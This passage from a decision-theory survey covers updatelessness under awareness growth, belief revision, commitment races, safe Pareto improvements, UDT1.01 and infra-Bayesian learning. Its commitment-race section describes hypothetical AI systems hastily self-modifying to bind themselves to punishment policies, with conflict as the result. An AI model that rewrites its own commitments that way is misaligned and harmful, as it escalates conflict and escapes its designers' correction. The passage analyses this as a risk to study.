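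| Alice's response to awareness growth | Value if c = 5% | Value if c = 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the old plan and dare | −0.5 | −5 |
| Follow the best policy by the revised prior | −0.5 (dare) | −1 (swerve) |
| Update on the predictor's move and swerve | −1 | −1 |

The column for 5% shows that open-mindedness differs from updating. Alice dares even though she can work out that she is about to crash. A normal predictor would have foreseen her policy and swerved, so this one must be crazy. She accepts the crash for the same reason that she pays Omega after tails.

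To do this, she has to judge how likely the crazy type was before she saw anything, but she thought of it only because the predictor dared. If she lets that observation raise c, she is updating, and she will swerve whenever a predictor dares. The hardest part of the proposal to carry out is probably keeping the new idea separate from the evidence that prompted it. This is even harder in mathematics, where an agent might first think of a statement while reading its proof, and would then have to assign the statement a probability that ignores the proof.

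### Ex ante optimality against unexploitability

Others can influence an open-minded agent by bringing new possibilities to its attention. Macé, Clifton and Kollin call an agent awareness growth-exploitable if, for some priors, some type of adversary does best by making the agent aware of something, and this leaves the agent worse off. The agent is worse off if, judged by the new prior, the policies it considers best after its awareness grows earn less against that type of adversary than the policies it considered best before.

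The other property they want is ex ante optimality, which requires the agent to follow the policy that is best under the prior it now thinks it should have had. The two properties can conflict. For example, suppose Alice's revised prior gives the crazy type a probability of 20%.

1. By daring, a normal predictor can make Alice think of the crazy type.
2. By her revised prior, never giving way is worth −2 and giving way is worth −1. Ex ante optimality therefore tells her to swerve.
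3. A normal predictor foresees this and dares. Alice gets −1 from it, whereas she would have got 0 by keeping her original plan, so she is exploitable.
4. To be unexploitable, she must dare even after thinking of the crazy type. The normal predictor then swerves, but her policy is worth only −2, so it isn't ex ante optimal.

No policy has both properties here. The same conflict can arise whenever an adversary benefits from making the agent aware of something, and the agent does worse against that adversary by changing its mind but still does best on average over all the worlds it now considers. When c is below 10%, the conflict does not arise, because Alice would dare in any case.

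Macé and his co-authors define two versions of open-minded updatelessness, each of which keeps one of the properties. The ex ante optimal version always follows the policy that is best under the revised prior. The unexploitable version does the same unless changing its policy would make it exploitable. In that case, it accepts only policies that it found acceptable before its awareness grew. In Chicken, the unexploitable Alice never gives way, and crashes whenever she meets a crazy predictor.

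They prefer the ex ante optimal version, and the example supports them. If Alice had known about crazy predictors from the start and given them the same 20%, she would also have planned to give way, and a normal predictor would also have dared. So being exploited leaves her no worse off than if she had been fully aware all along. She does worse only than if she had stayed unaware of crazy predictors, which would have gone badly for her against a crazy one.

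This defence is weaker if the adversary can choose which possibilities she thinks of. Suppose that with full awareness Alice would give 60% to the normal type, 20% to the crazy type and 20% to admirers, who swerve and then give 10 to anyone who never gives way. Never giving way would then be worth −2 + 2 = 0, and giving way −0.8. But if a normal predictor makes her think of the crazy type but not of admirers, and she keeps the other two probabilities in proportion, c becomes 25%. Never giving way now seems worth −2.5, so she gives way. Her policy is optimal by the prior she has been led to adopt, but not by the one she would have with full awareness. Others may even behave strangely on purpose to make her think of a possibility, which is one way a commitment race can begin.

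An open-minded agent may also want to stop being open-minded. Macé and his co-authors think this happens only if open-mindedness takes more computation, the agent expects it to lead to beliefs or preferences that it doesn't now endorse, or others respond differently to a closed-minded agent. For example, a fixed policy may be easier to simulate and therefore more effective as a threat.

### Keeping the old proportions

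The proposal so far doesn't tell Alice what c should be. The best-known rule for changing probabilities when awareness grows is reverse Bayesianism, which the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø introduced. For any two incompatible hypotheses A and B that the agent had already considered, it requires that

P(A) / P(B) = P⁺(A) / P⁺(B),

where P gives the probabilities before the growth and P⁺ those after it. Someone who thinks tonight's film is twice as likely to be in German as in French should still think so when it occurs to her that it might be a drama.

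The rule doesn't determine how much probability the new hypothesis should get. In the original example, Alice had only one hypothesis about the predictor, so there is no ratio to preserve and c could be anything. The rule can still matter if she had several. Suppose she had also considered a timid predictor who always swerves, and thought the normal type four times as likely. If she now gives the crazy type 5%, the rule leaves 76% for the normal type and 19% for the timid one. Never giving way is worth −0.5 and giving way −0.81, so she dares. If the ratio were reversed, giving way would be worth −0.24 and she would swerve.

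Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, argue that rational people often break this rule, because a new possibility can be evidence about the old ones. A man sees his partner enter his best friend's house after she said she would be working late, and concludes that they are having an affair. A friend points out that they may be planning his surprise party. He now thinks an affair is less likely relative to mere friendship, although he had already considered both. Alice's ratio could change in the same way. Once she thinks of drivers who would rather crash than yield, she might realise that timid drivers would rarely last long in this game.

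Steele and Stefánsson reject one defence of the rule, which says that awareness grows first, with all ratios intact, and that separate learning then changes them. They object that nothing would explain the second step. They also consider a weaker rule, which preserves the old probabilities conditional on the truth lying among the old possibilities. This rule also fails when the new idea only divides old possibilities more finely, because it then requires the old probabilities to stay exactly as they were. They conclude that there is no clear boundary between the beliefs that awareness growth affects and those it doesn't. An open-minded agent may therefore have to reconsider its whole prior, rather than just add one hypothesis and lower the probabilities of the others.

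*Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes* (Mahtani 2020) gives two cases that make the rule hard to repair by restricting it. In one, you are staying with Bob, who rents a room from a landlord living in the same flat, and you hear singing in the shower. You think Bob and the landlord are equally likely to be the singer. Then it occurs to you that there may be another tenant. It seems reasonable to keep Bob and the landlord equally likely, which makes "the singer is a tenant" more likely than "the singer is the landlord".

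In the other case, someone is about to toss a fair coin, and you believe that the tails side always shows a lion. Then you realise that some coins show Stonehenge instead. Heads and tails should still be equally likely, so "lion" must become less likely than heads. The two cases have the same logical form, because in each, one of two equally likely outcomes turns out to have a second variety. But a different ratio should stay fixed in each case, so no restriction based on logical form can determine which one.

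Mahtani's explanation is that people already have attitudes towards possibilities that haven't consciously occurred to them. A first-time visitor to the flat would be only mildly surprised to learn of another tenant, whereas an old friend of Bob's would be astonished. Perhaps the two had assigned it different probabilities all along. If so, Alice can ask how surprised she would have been to hear of crazy predictors, and an open-minded revision partly recovers what her prior already contained. This gives her some protection against choosing c to suit the moment. It helps less with radically new ideas, which Mahtani doesn't claim her account covers.

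In *Awareness revision and belief extension*, Roussos (2024) draws a different lesson from Mahtani's cases. He thinks we first need a theory of how the set of possibilities changes, and then a rule, such as reverse Bayesianism, for extending probabilities to the new set. An updateless agent would need such a theory too, because "the prior I should have had" is undefined until we know which possibilities the prior covers.

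### Whether any rule fixes the new prior

Pettigrew (2022), in *How Should your Beliefs Change When your Awareness Grows?*, takes six arguments for ordinary conditioning on evidence and finds that they no longer all support the same conclusion when applied to awareness growth.

Two of the arguments rely on ranking plans for changing one's beliefs by their expected value. The agent can't calculate that value here because her possible worlds don't specify which new ideas she will have, so these arguments allow any change. Two others require her present probabilities to be a weighted average of those she might later adopt. This rules out very little, since one strange response can balance another. The last two require her to keep her old probabilities when she merely divides a possibility more finely, but don't constrain her when she thinks of something wholly new.

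Pettigrew thinks even a requirement to keep the old probabilities is too strict. For example, you might think Jan is equally likely to be a liberal, a centrist or a conservative, and then discover that there are two kinds of liberal. With no information about how common each view is, you might reasonably give each of the four positions a probability of 1/4, which raises the probability that Jan is a liberal from 1/3 to 1/2. You would have chosen these probabilities if you had known about all four positions from the start.

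Pettigrew thinks the arguments bind someone only while her old probabilities have authority for her, and a new idea can end that authority. She may then set a fresh prior over the larger set of possibilities and update it on all her evidence. An open-minded updateless agent sets the fresh prior but doesn't update it. But if Pettigrew is right, rationality often permits more than one fresh prior. One Alice might settle on a c of 5% and dare, while another settles on 20% and swerves, and neither need have made a mistake. Alice can then use ex ante optimality to work out what follows from her revised prior, but not to decide whether to trust that prior.

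He does give a reason not to leave the new possibility at probability zero. If Alice were still certain that the predictor is normal, she would pay $1 for a ticket worth $1 if the predictor is normal and nothing if it is crazy. She can't gain from this purchase, and now that she has thought of the crazy type, she can see how she might lose. This counts against closed-mindedness, but it rules out only c = 0.

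### Reserving some probability in advance

Another approach is to give some probability from the outset to "something I haven't thought of", which philosophers call a catch-all. Awareness growth then divides the catch-all into more specific possibilities without changing the overall set. Critics object that nobody can sensibly assign a probability to a hypothesis without knowing its content. Steele and Stefánsson doubt that an agent could make sense of such a hypothesis, since she can't list the possibilities it is supposed to cover. They also think it far from obvious that rationality requires her to have a catch-all, though they leave the question open.

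*The Nature of Awareness Growth* (de Canson 2024) defends catch-alls and, with them, the orthodox Bayesian view that the set of possibilities is fixed and agents change their probabilities by conditioning. People can know a good deal about a hypothesis they can't state. Someone who has never heard of short stories receives a wrapped book and wonders whether it is a novel or a poetry collection. If she knows the giver loves experimental literature, she may have good reason to think it is neither. A physicist who knows how many successful theories have failed may likewise expect the true theory to be one nobody has formulated yet. Familiar hypotheses can be just as hard to assess, for example if the person with the book has no idea whether the giver prefers novels or poems.

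A catch-all hypothesis would let Alice plan for crazy predictors before she had thought of them. She can describe a predictor that dares even though she never swerves, even if she can't explain why one would. If she assigns all such cases a total probability above 10%, UDT already tells her to swerve when the predictor dares, so she doesn't need to revise her prior at the last moment.

But suppose she gave them only 5% and planned to dare. Later she realises that evolution could have given some drivers a taste for crashing, and decides 30% would have been a better prior. De Canson shows how to represent the new idea by dividing up the old 5%, but the division alone doesn't tell Alice whether to raise the total. If she keeps it at 5%, she dares, just as a closed-minded agent would. If she raises it to 30%, she swerves, and a normal predictor who knows she reasons this way can profit by daring.

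## Two updateless agents in a game of Chicken

The normal predictor that Alice met forecast her policy and chose its best response, so she could treat that response as a fact about her surroundings. If the other driver is also updateless, each driver's best policy depends on the other's policy, which the other driver is choosing in the same way.

Suppose each driver gets 3 if both swerve and 0 if they crash. If only one goes straight, that driver gets 4 and the other gets 1. Either driver can commit to going straight whatever the other does. Let p be her prior probability that the other will yield to this commitment. Committing is then worth 4p. Swerving is worth at most 3, so committing is better if p is above 75%.

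Two drivers are each 80% sure that the other will yield, so both commit to driving straight, and they crash. Neither miscalculated, because each followed the best policy according to her own prior, which is all that UDT requires.

Game theorists would add that the drivers' beliefs about each other should be correct. In a Nash equilibrium, each player does the best she can given what the other actually does. But Chicken has three equilibria. In two of them, one driver goes straight and the other swerves. In the third, each swerves half the time, which is worth 2 to each on average and ends in a crash one time in four. Correct beliefs alone don't determine which of these the drivers should expect.

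The drivers still face a game of Chicken when they choose policies instead of moves. A driver does best never to yield if the other yields to commitments, and to yield if the other never yields.

### Copies and strangers

Two copies of one program, with the same prior and in the same situation, have a much easier problem. Whatever policy one of them picks, the other picks too, much as a single agent with an erased memory has to coordinate its two presses of a button. If the policy is to swerve with probability s, each copy expects

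3s² + s(1 − s)(1 + 4) = 5s − 2s².

This rises all the way to s = 1, so both copies swerve and get 3.

The drivers needn't be exact copies for swerving to be the better choice. Let c be the probability that the other driver does whatever this one does. Swerving is worth 3c + (1 − c) and going straight is worth 4(1 − c), so swerving is better whenever c is above one-half. The two drivers who crashed each believed instead that going straight would probably make the other swerve. UDT takes beliefs like these, about how the other driver's choice depends on one's own, from the prior.

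Machines with different designers, priors and values may have little reason to expect one another to choose similarly. They all want to avoid a crash, but each also wants to be the one who gets the payoff of 4.

### Racing to commit

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, considers agents who care only about the consequences of their acts and not about how they came to face their options. He calls them bullies because they threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and cowards because they give in to credible threats unless their reputation matters enough. When two such agents meet, the one who commits first has great power over the other. In Chicken, a driver can win by throwing her steering wheel out of the window while the other driver still has his.

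Here, an agent commits "first" if it does so before learning of the other's commitment. Each agent learns about the other at its own pace, partly by working out how the other reasons, and gives in to whatever commitments it has learned of so far. A driver who commits before thinking about her opponent is therefore first, even if he committed last year. Both drivers can be first in this sense, in which case they crash.

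Each driver also has a good reason to keep thinking, since a commitment made in ignorance may be a bad one. But if she thinks about her opponent long enough, she may discover that he has already committed, in which case her best reply is to swerve. Kokotajlo compares this to the centipede game, in which two players take turns deciding whether to stop. The total prize grows as long as they continue, but each wants to stop just before the other does.

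Becoming updateless amounts to making many commitments at once. *Open-Minded Updatelessness* notes that agents known to be updateless have an advantage over updateful ones in a race to commit first, so an early AI system might hastily adopt a crude form of updatelessness.

*The Commitment Races problem* gives an example of how this could go wrong. Two AI systems think briefly about game theory and then modify themselves to punish bullies severely. The first defines bullying as demanding more than Nash's bargaining solution would give, and the second as demanding more than the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each party the same fraction of the most it could hope to get. Suppose they later have $100 to divide, and the first has no use for more than $50. Nash's solution is an even split, while the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives the first $33.33 and the second $66.67. Each system regards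 the other's demand as bullying, and they end up at war.

Kokotajlo didn't think such disasters were the default, and he wasn't certain the problem was big. Threats and damaging fights are fairly rare among people, but people can't bind themselves at will, whereas a program may be able to do so just by changing its code. When he first learned about updatelessness, he resolved to be updateless from then on. He was later glad that he hadn't been able to bind himself.

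One objector doubted that updateless agents could race to commit, because each agent's algorithm was always going to return a particular answer, and an agent that calculates for longer only discovers its decision later. Soto replied that neither agent knows these answers in advance. An agent that is still uncertain may believe that being aggressive makes the other more likely to back down, for instance because the other is simulating it. This reply seems right, since the drivers who were 80% sure had this kind of belief and needed no other reason to commit.

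### How much to let information count

In 2024, Soto traced commitment races to the same trade-off he had found with logical facts. The drawback of responding to what you learn in a game is that other agents can use your responses to control your acts.

Suppose a driver in a game of Chicken thinks that 80% of opponents would yield to a commitment and 20% would never yield. She can commit to going straight without finding out what her opponent will do, or she can find out first and then make the best reply. If she finds out first, some opponents who would have yielded may notice and go straight, because they know she will swerve.

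| Her policy | Against those who would yield to a commitment | Against those who never yield | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit without looking | 4 | 0 | 3.2 |
| Look, and nobody takes advantage | 4 | 1 | 3.4 |
| Look, and a quarter of the yielding kind take advantage | 3.25 | 1 | 2.8 |

If a fraction m of the yielding kind take advantage, looking is worth 3.4 − 2.4m, which beats committing blindly only if m is below one-twelfth, or about 8%. A driver who thinks that 60% of opponents would yield should look as long as m is below about 22%. So if both drivers think m is 15%, the first commits blindly and the second looks, and each choice is correct given that driver's prior.

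Neither driver can safely decide what to do by investigating her opponent first, because investigating is one of the policies she has to choose between. Even a rough guess at what the opponent will do is a crude form of investigation. Soto therefore doubts that any rule could work for every prior.

Soto also considered, but did not settle, whether competition would favour agents that commit early or agents that update. An agent that commits early stakes a great deal on its prior, so agents that update might last longer, as cautious gamblers outlast those who bet everything. But agents that update might lose most of what they have to agents that exploit them.

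### Whether greater ability would help

According to Soto, Yudkowsky expects superintelligent agents to be clever enough to avoid commitment races and coordinate on a Pareto-optimal outcome, one in which no party could do better without another doing worse. It is usually sensible to expect much more capable agents to solve problems that we can't.

Soto answers that this works for tasks of fixed difficulty. As a machine improves at Go, it gets better at beating a human but not at beating an equally improved copy of itself. Similarly, more capable agents can find better ways to coordinate, but also better ways to get a larger share, and both sides improve at once. Their ability to coordinate might improve faster, but Soto regards that as a further assumption. He thought it less likely than not that most superintelligences would coordinate easily from the start.

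The comparison with Go isn't exact, because one player's gain at Go is the other's loss, whereas both drivers lose from a crash. The drivers can therefore put some of their ability into the shared aim of avoiding one. But they still compete for the payoff of 4, and that competition leads them to commit too early. Yudkowsky's expectation seems more plausible for agents that can examine each other before either commits than for agents that commit without knowing about each other.

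*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a forum post from April 2025, defended the optimistic view ("ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence). It argued that an agent can easily resist the other side's influence by not simulating the other side until it has committed itself. Within four days, its author announced a potentially fatal flaw and fell back on the weaker claim that, if both sides race and their commitments overlap only slightly, the proposed method might still keep the overlap from escalating into a disaster.

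### Partial remedies

A driver can make her commitment conditional. One of Soto's readers suggested answering a bully by going straight just often enough that he would have done better by coordinating. Suppose she swerves if her opponent will swerve too, but goes straight with probability r if he has committed to going straight. The bully then expects 4(1 − r), compared with the 3 he would get by swerving, so bullying leaves him worse off whenever r is above one-quarter. At r = 30%, he expects 2.8. Two drivers who both follow this policy can swerve and get 3 each.

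Her policy can deter the bully only if he learns of it before he commits. Against someone who committed without knowing about it, she expects 0.7 instead of the 1 she would get by swerving, and they crash 30% of the time. Soto asked why she should want to go straight once she knows that the other driver will, unless she cares about fairness for its own sake. An updateless driver can answer that the policy's expected gains outweighed its expected losses beforehand, but only if her prior gave enough probability to opponents who could be deterred.

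The two sides must also agree on what is fair, though a graded response reduces the damage if they don't. In the dispute over $100, the first machine demands $50, but the second thinks the first's fair share is $33.33. The second could accept the demand slightly less than two-thirds of the time, which would give the first slightly less than $33.33 on average. The talks would then fail about a third of the time instead of always.

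Agents that can read each other's programs have another option. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) cites work on cooperation between such agents going back decades. In Chicken, a driver could submit a simple program that swerves if the other driver's program has identical text and goes straight otherwise. If both drivers submit it, each gets 3. If only one does, that driver goes straight and the other gets at most 1.

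This program is fragile, because two drivers whose versions differ by a single comma will crash. A more flexible program would do its part of a joint plan whenever it assigned a high enough probability to the other doing its part. This works only if each side can check that the program it reads is the one that will run, and the two propose compatible plans. Both must also be willing to read before they commit. As Soto points out, reading the other's program is a way of thinking about what the other will do, and an agent in a commitment race may be afraid to do that.

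Safe Pareto improvements make the worst outcome of the game less harmful without changing how the agents play it. Suppose both drivers agree in advance that whenever they would have crashed, they will stop short and each pay a fine, which leaves each with 0.5 instead of 0. If they otherwise drive as before, neither can be worse off, whatever policies they had. They don't need to agree about who should yield or how likely the other is to yield. Soto suggests that people might teach a young AI system about such improvements before it makes a naive commitment.

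The condition that they drive exactly as before is hard to meet. If p is the probability that the other driver yields, committing with the fine in place of a crash is worth 4p + 0.5(1 − p), which exceeds 3 once p is above about 71%. Two drivers who are each 73% sure that the other will yield might have swerved and received 3 each when a crash was worth 0. If they respond to the milder penalty, they both commit and get 0.5. To preserve the improvement, they have to treat the fine as if it were as bad as a crash, and each must be able to trust the other to do so. They also have to make the agreement before either commits to real crashes.

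### Agents that predict themselves

Copies can count on each other to swerve, but an agent may first have to find out whether it is facing a copy. Meulemans and colleagues describe ideal agents that can learn this. These agents assign prior probabilities to whole universes, each of which includes the agent itself. They predict their own acts as well as their observations and update on both, whereas a learning agent in the usual mathematical models predicts its surroundings but treats its own behaviour as separate. They then choose much as EDT recommends, treating their own acts as evidence about what similar agents will do.

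In one example, two identical agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly, with the payoffs used earlier, and care only about the current round. Each begins with probability α that the other is a copy, and otherwise expects a policy drawn independently from the same prior. Let m be the prior probability that a single policy would have defected in every round so far against an opponent who also defected. After a run of mutual defection, the probability that the other is a copy is

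α / (α + (1 − α)m).

This probability rises as m falls, because one such policy explains both players' behaviour if they are copies, while two are needed if they are independent. Cooperating becomes the better choice once the probability exceeds one-half.

With α at 20%, the agents defect at first and start to cooperate when m drops below 25%. With α at 5%, m would have to drop below about 5.3%. If a tenth of the prior belongs to policies that always defect against a defector, m never drops that low, and two perfect copies defect forever. Meulemans and colleagues argue for a high α on grounds of simplicity, since the description of a universe with two identical agents is roughly half as long as that of a universe with two different agents of similar complexity.

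They also show how idealized agents can predict one another without an endless regress of "I think that you think". If an agent's prior gives the actual universe some probability, its predictions of what will happen converge on the truth, but its predictions about acts it never tries need not become accurate. When agents also have to learn the payoffs from experience, any set of deterministic policies can be stable, given suitable beliefs. Two drivers could crash every day because each is certain that swerving would be worse, and since neither ever swerves, neither would find out whether that is true.

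These agents predict themselves, but they aren't updateless, because they condition on everything they have observed and done. Like other followers of EDT, they would therefore cooperate with a known twin but refuse to pay Omega after tails. Meulemans and colleagues set aside functional decision theory and a version of EDT that evaluates whole policies, partly because both are hard to formalize in their framework. In Chicken, one of their agents would swerve once it was convinced that the other driver would go straight regardless, so a driver who could convince it would get 4.

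## Observations that cannot be planned for: updateless agents that learn and explore

Two drivers who crash every day because neither ever swerves never learn what swerving would be worth. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes the same problem for a single agent that can take either $5 or $10 and uses a logical inductor to predict the result. If the agent believes that taking the $10 would leave it with nothing, it takes the $5 every time and never observes anything that contradicts its belief.

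The usual remedy is to try every act occasionally. But UDT chooses between policies, and trying an act once can give a false idea of the policy it belongs to.

### Trying a policy instead of an act

Suppose Omega visits every day and tosses a new coin. On tails it asks for $100. On heads it pays $10,000 with a probability equal to the share of its last 1,000 requests that the agent granted. An agent that has always paid now refuses once, as an experiment. It saves $100, but its chance of a prize on heads drops from 100% to 99.9% until Omega has made another thousand requests. That costs the agent about $10,000 in the long run. Over the next ten visits, though, the expected loss is only about $50, and there is a 99.5% chance that the agent loses no prize because of the refusal. It will probably conclude that refusing saves $100 and costs nothing.

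The agent learns more by refusing a hundred requests in a row. Its chance of a prize then falls to 90%, and it misses about ten of the next hundred prizes. Each refusal eventually costs $10,000 − $100 = $9,900, so the experiment costs $990,000, the income from 200 ordinary visits. An agent that runs one such experiment in its first 10,000 visits gives up 2% of its income. It can lower that share by leaving longer and longer gaps between later experiments.

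An agent that starts out refusing has more to gain. One payment costs $100 and raises its chance of a prize by a tenth of a percentage point, so an agent that tests single acts will probably go on refusing. An agent that pays a hundred times in a row spends $10,000 and then wins about ten of the next hundred prizes, worth $100,000 in total.

These experiments work because this Omega bases its predictions on the agent's past acts. A predictor that understood the agent's plan would know that the agent meant to resume paying after the hundredth refusal. Nesov's Omega plays only once, so the agent can't experiment with it. Experimenting also becomes impractical when there are many policies. With three acts and ten observations, trying each of the 59,049 policies for a hundred requests would take almost six million requests.

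### What an agent can plan for

In the LessWrong series *UDT1.01*, Diffractor (2024) looks for a version of UDT that an agent with limited computing power could use. An agent using UDT1.1 needs to know how every policy would affect every observation. In a problem with ten steps, and two acts and two possible observations per step, a complete description of these effects takes more than 10^300 numbers. UDT puts all this information into the prior, with no account of where it comes from.

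No agent could learn it from experience either, unless the possible environments have some structure. For any policy, one can invent an environment that rewards that policy and punishes every other. An agent that took all such environments seriously could never learn what to do in general.

Diffractor distinguishes plannable observations from unplanned ones. "The coin landed tails" is plannable, because the agent can write down a response beforehand. An estimate that the agent reaches by thinking, such as how strongly Omega's prize depends on its answer, is normally unplanned. The agent could add such estimates to its list of observations, but choosing good responses to them would require further estimates, which would also be unplanned.

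To make the problem manageable, Diffractor assumes that changing the agent's response in one situation shifts the probabilities elsewhere by an amount that doesn't depend on the rest of its policy. The agent then needs only a table of influences, with about four million entries in the ten-step problem. An influence of 0.03 means that switching acts in one situation changes the probability of an observation in another by three percentage points. The agent can simplify the calculation further by estimating only how each response affects its total expected utility, without tracking which situations the benefit comes from. The table still grows exponentially with the number of steps.

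We can also use influences to tell when an early plan will override what the agent has learned since. Roughly, the agent compares the prior probability of its present situation with its act's influence on what happened at the start. If the situation had a prior probability of 1% and the act has an influence of 3%, the effect on the start matters more.

A stricter form of the assumption limits how often this can happen. If ten different responses could each shift one probability by 20 points, some policy would combine them to shift it by 200 points, which is impossible. So the influences on any one observation can add up to at most 1, and the agent should expect to defer to its starting self about once or less. This prevents lizards from making one reward depend heavily on everything the agent does in its life. Learning-UDT seems to require a restricted prior of this sort. But the stricter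 assumption doesn't exclude Omega's weekly visits after a single toss, because each week's prize depends on a different response. The agent might also go on deferring forever after observations it thought very improbable.

### How UDT1.01 chooses

Even with this assumption, the best response in one situation can depend on the rest of the policy. Diffractor's example is an agent that can take a safe 0.5 or fight a monster, which gives 1 if the monster is unprepared and 0 otherwise. The monster is prepared with the same probability p that the agent fights. The policy is worth

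0.5(1 − p) + p(1 − p) = 0.5 + 0.5p − p²,

which is highest at p = 1/4, where it equals 9/16.

UDT1.01 checks only whether fighting slightly more often would help, rather than searching for this maximum, and fights if it would. Fighting more often helps whenever p is below 1/4, so an agent that expects to fight less than a quarter of the time fights, and one that expects to fight more often plays safe. If the agent's predictions about itself are good, both those predictions and how often it fights should settle near 1/4.

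The general rule, as the posts outline it, has four steps. After each plannable observation, the agent

1. estimates what it would do in this and other situations;
2. estimates, for each available act, what would change if it were slightly more likely to perform that act here;
3. adds up the effects on its future, on its past and on other branches, with a correction for mistakes it expected its later self to make;
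4. performs the act with the highest total.

For each effect in the third step, the agent uses the beliefs of a particular self. For effects on the future, it uses its present beliefs. For effects on its past, such as whether a blackmailer went ahead, it uses the beliefs of the earlier self who expected the decision to have that effect. For effects on other branches, it uses the beliefs of the latest self who didn't yet know which branch it was in. An even earlier self would have left the decision to this better-informed one, and a later self would ignore the branches it had ruled out.

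In counterfactual mugging, the agent pays because its latest self who didn't know how the coin would land is the one just before the toss. UDT1.01 essentially dates the prior separately for each effect instead of using a single date. This seems an improvement, since the agent can use everything it learned before the toss.

It is normally best to leave a decision to a later self, who will know more. The correction covers cases where committing now is better because an opponent can see the commitment but can't predict a free choice made later. In a game of Chicken, for example, throwing out the steering wheel may sway a driver who would never have guessed that the agent was going to go straight anyway. None of these considerations is absolutely binding, and the agent may break with an earlier plan if the stakes turn out to be far higher than its earlier self imagined.

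### What UDT1.01 would guarantee

The series aims for a modest guarantee. In any plannable situation, the agent should do no worse than if it had committed to an act and ignored everything unplanned, since otherwise it would be better off not thinking.

Diffractor reports that if an agent uses any mixture of decision rules after some plannable observation, adding a small amount of UDT1.01 to the mixture is at least as good as adding the same amount of any other rule. Diffractor calls the assumptions behind this "concerningly strong", and couldn't get the rule to work with a logical inductor supplying the beliefs. According to the series index, the algorithm will appear in the eighth of ten posts, but in December 2025 the index still listed only the first five. The result is therefore best treated as a claim that others can't yet fully check.

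It also concerns only small changes to one response at a time, so in the two-button problem UDT1.01 can settle on red twice, as UDT1 can. Diffractor deliberately does not try to coordinate separate responses, and hopes that an agent with many responses to adjust will rarely get stuck at a bad policy. This conjecture is based partly on the success of similar step-by-step methods in training neural networks.

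### Beliefs that leave part of the world open

UDT1.01 still depends on sensible beliefs about a world that contains predictors and other agents. Such a world is usually too complicated for any of the agent's hypotheses to describe exactly. If Alice simulates Bob simulating Alice, her simulation never ends. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of learning agents, pointed out in a 2021 AXRP podcast interview that an agent reasoning about itself has the same problem, since it can't contain a perfect model of itself. Learning theorists call a problem nonrealizable if the true environment is not among the learner's hypotheses.

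Infra-Bayesianism, which nLab's *infra-Bayesianism* attributes to Kosoy and Alex Appel, is a theory of learning in such settings. A hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, and the agent judges a policy by its worst expected result within the set. In an example discussed in AXRP's episode *14* (2022), an agent sees one bit a day and has a theory about the even-numbered bits but no idea what governs the odd ones. Its hypothesis contains every distribution that fits the theory, whatever that distribution implies about the odd bits.

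Kosoy replied that it is unclear how to average over the set instead when there are infinitely many dimensions. Averaging can also turn ignorance into a definite opinion. An agent that treated the odd bits as fair coin tosses would bet on them at slightly favourable odds, even against someone who knew them in advance.

The umbrella-carrier planned to leave her heavy umbrella at home, but she didn't know how accurate the forecaster was, and judging by the worst case made her abandon the plan. Kosoy and Appel's way of updating prevents this. For each distribution in the set, the agent remembers how probable the observation was and how much expected utility its policy earns in the branches that did not occur.

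Let a be the forecaster's accuracy. After a forecast of rain, leaving the umbrella at home is worth 0.5 × 10(1 − a) in this branch. Her plan to leave it after a dry forecast is worth 0.5 × 10a in the other. The total is 5 whatever a is. Carrying it now would make the total 0.5 × 4 + 5a, which is only 2 in the worst case, so she keeps to her plan. She has updated on the forecast but still counts the other branch, which requires her to know what she would have done there.

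### Turning a predictor into a worst case

The worst case can also take the place of a predictor. *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism* uses "semi-environments", in which the probabilities of observations may sum to less than 1. We can encode counterfactual mugging with two of them, one for each forecast Omega might make. If the agent's response to tails contradicts the forecast, the tails branch gets probability 0.

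In the following table, an outcome's loss is the amount by which it falls short of $10,000. Missing probability counts as no loss.

| Policy | Omega forecasts paying | Omega forecasts refusing | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × $10,100 = $5,050 | 0.5 × $10,000 = $5,000 | $5,050 |
| Refuse | 0.5 × $0 = $0 | 0.5 × $10,000 + 0.5 × $10,000 = $10,000 | $10,000 |

Both policies do worst when the forecast is correct. The agent pays, with the same $4,950 advantage as under UDT. Neither semi-environment contains a predictor that reads the agent's policy, so the dependence on the policy comes entirely from taking the worst case.

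Roughly, a learner can consider this hypothesis alongside others, such as that Omega never pays anybody. It follows the policy that is best under one hypothesis for a block of rounds, and drops the hypothesis if the results fall clearly short of what that hypothesis guaranteed. It can therefore reach the updateless policy without starting from a prior over all the ways a world might respond to policies. A commenter on *Infra-Bayesianism Distillation* asked why one shouldn't just combine ordinary Bayesian beliefs with UDT. The main answer was that the true environment may not be among the agent's hypotheses. This seems right, because in a puzzle that specifies the prior, UDT already leads to the same choices.

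The encoding fails if the forecast is about something the agent never gets to do. In Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, the predictor leaves out the million if it forecasts that the agent would take both boxes on seeing it. The agent then never sees the million, so it can't contradict the forecast and no probability goes missing. The worst case is an empty box under every policy, so the agent gains nothing by being willing to leave the $1,000.

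Repetition and a little noise can solve this. If the box is full by accident in 1% of rounds, an agent that would leave the $1,000 eventually has a chance to do so. After 300 rounds, a false forecast keeps only 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, of its probability. Without such accidents, the method can't handle predictions about situations that never arise.

### Regret

Learning theorists measure an agent's success by its regret, which is the amount the best policy for the true environment would have earned minus the amount the agent earned. A regret bound is an upper limit on this difference. If regret after T rounds is at most 10√T dollars, for example, the agent earns at most 10 cents per round less than the best policy over 10,000 rounds and at most 1 cent less over a million, so its average earnings approach the best possible as the number of rounds grows.

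When a hypothesis is a set of distributions, regret is naturally measured against the best result the hypothesis guarantees. Suppose the true hypothesis guarantees an average reward of 0.6 per round, though 0.9 is possible in the agent's actual environment. An agent that averages 0.6 then has no regret. It needs to assume only that the environment stays within the set, so the environment can behave differently every day.

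*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making (2025)* studies bounds for models of this kind. One class of models recommends a single act for each state and step, and predicts nothing about the others. Its only prediction about the recommended act is an inequality,

expected value of (reward + f(next state)) ≥ c,

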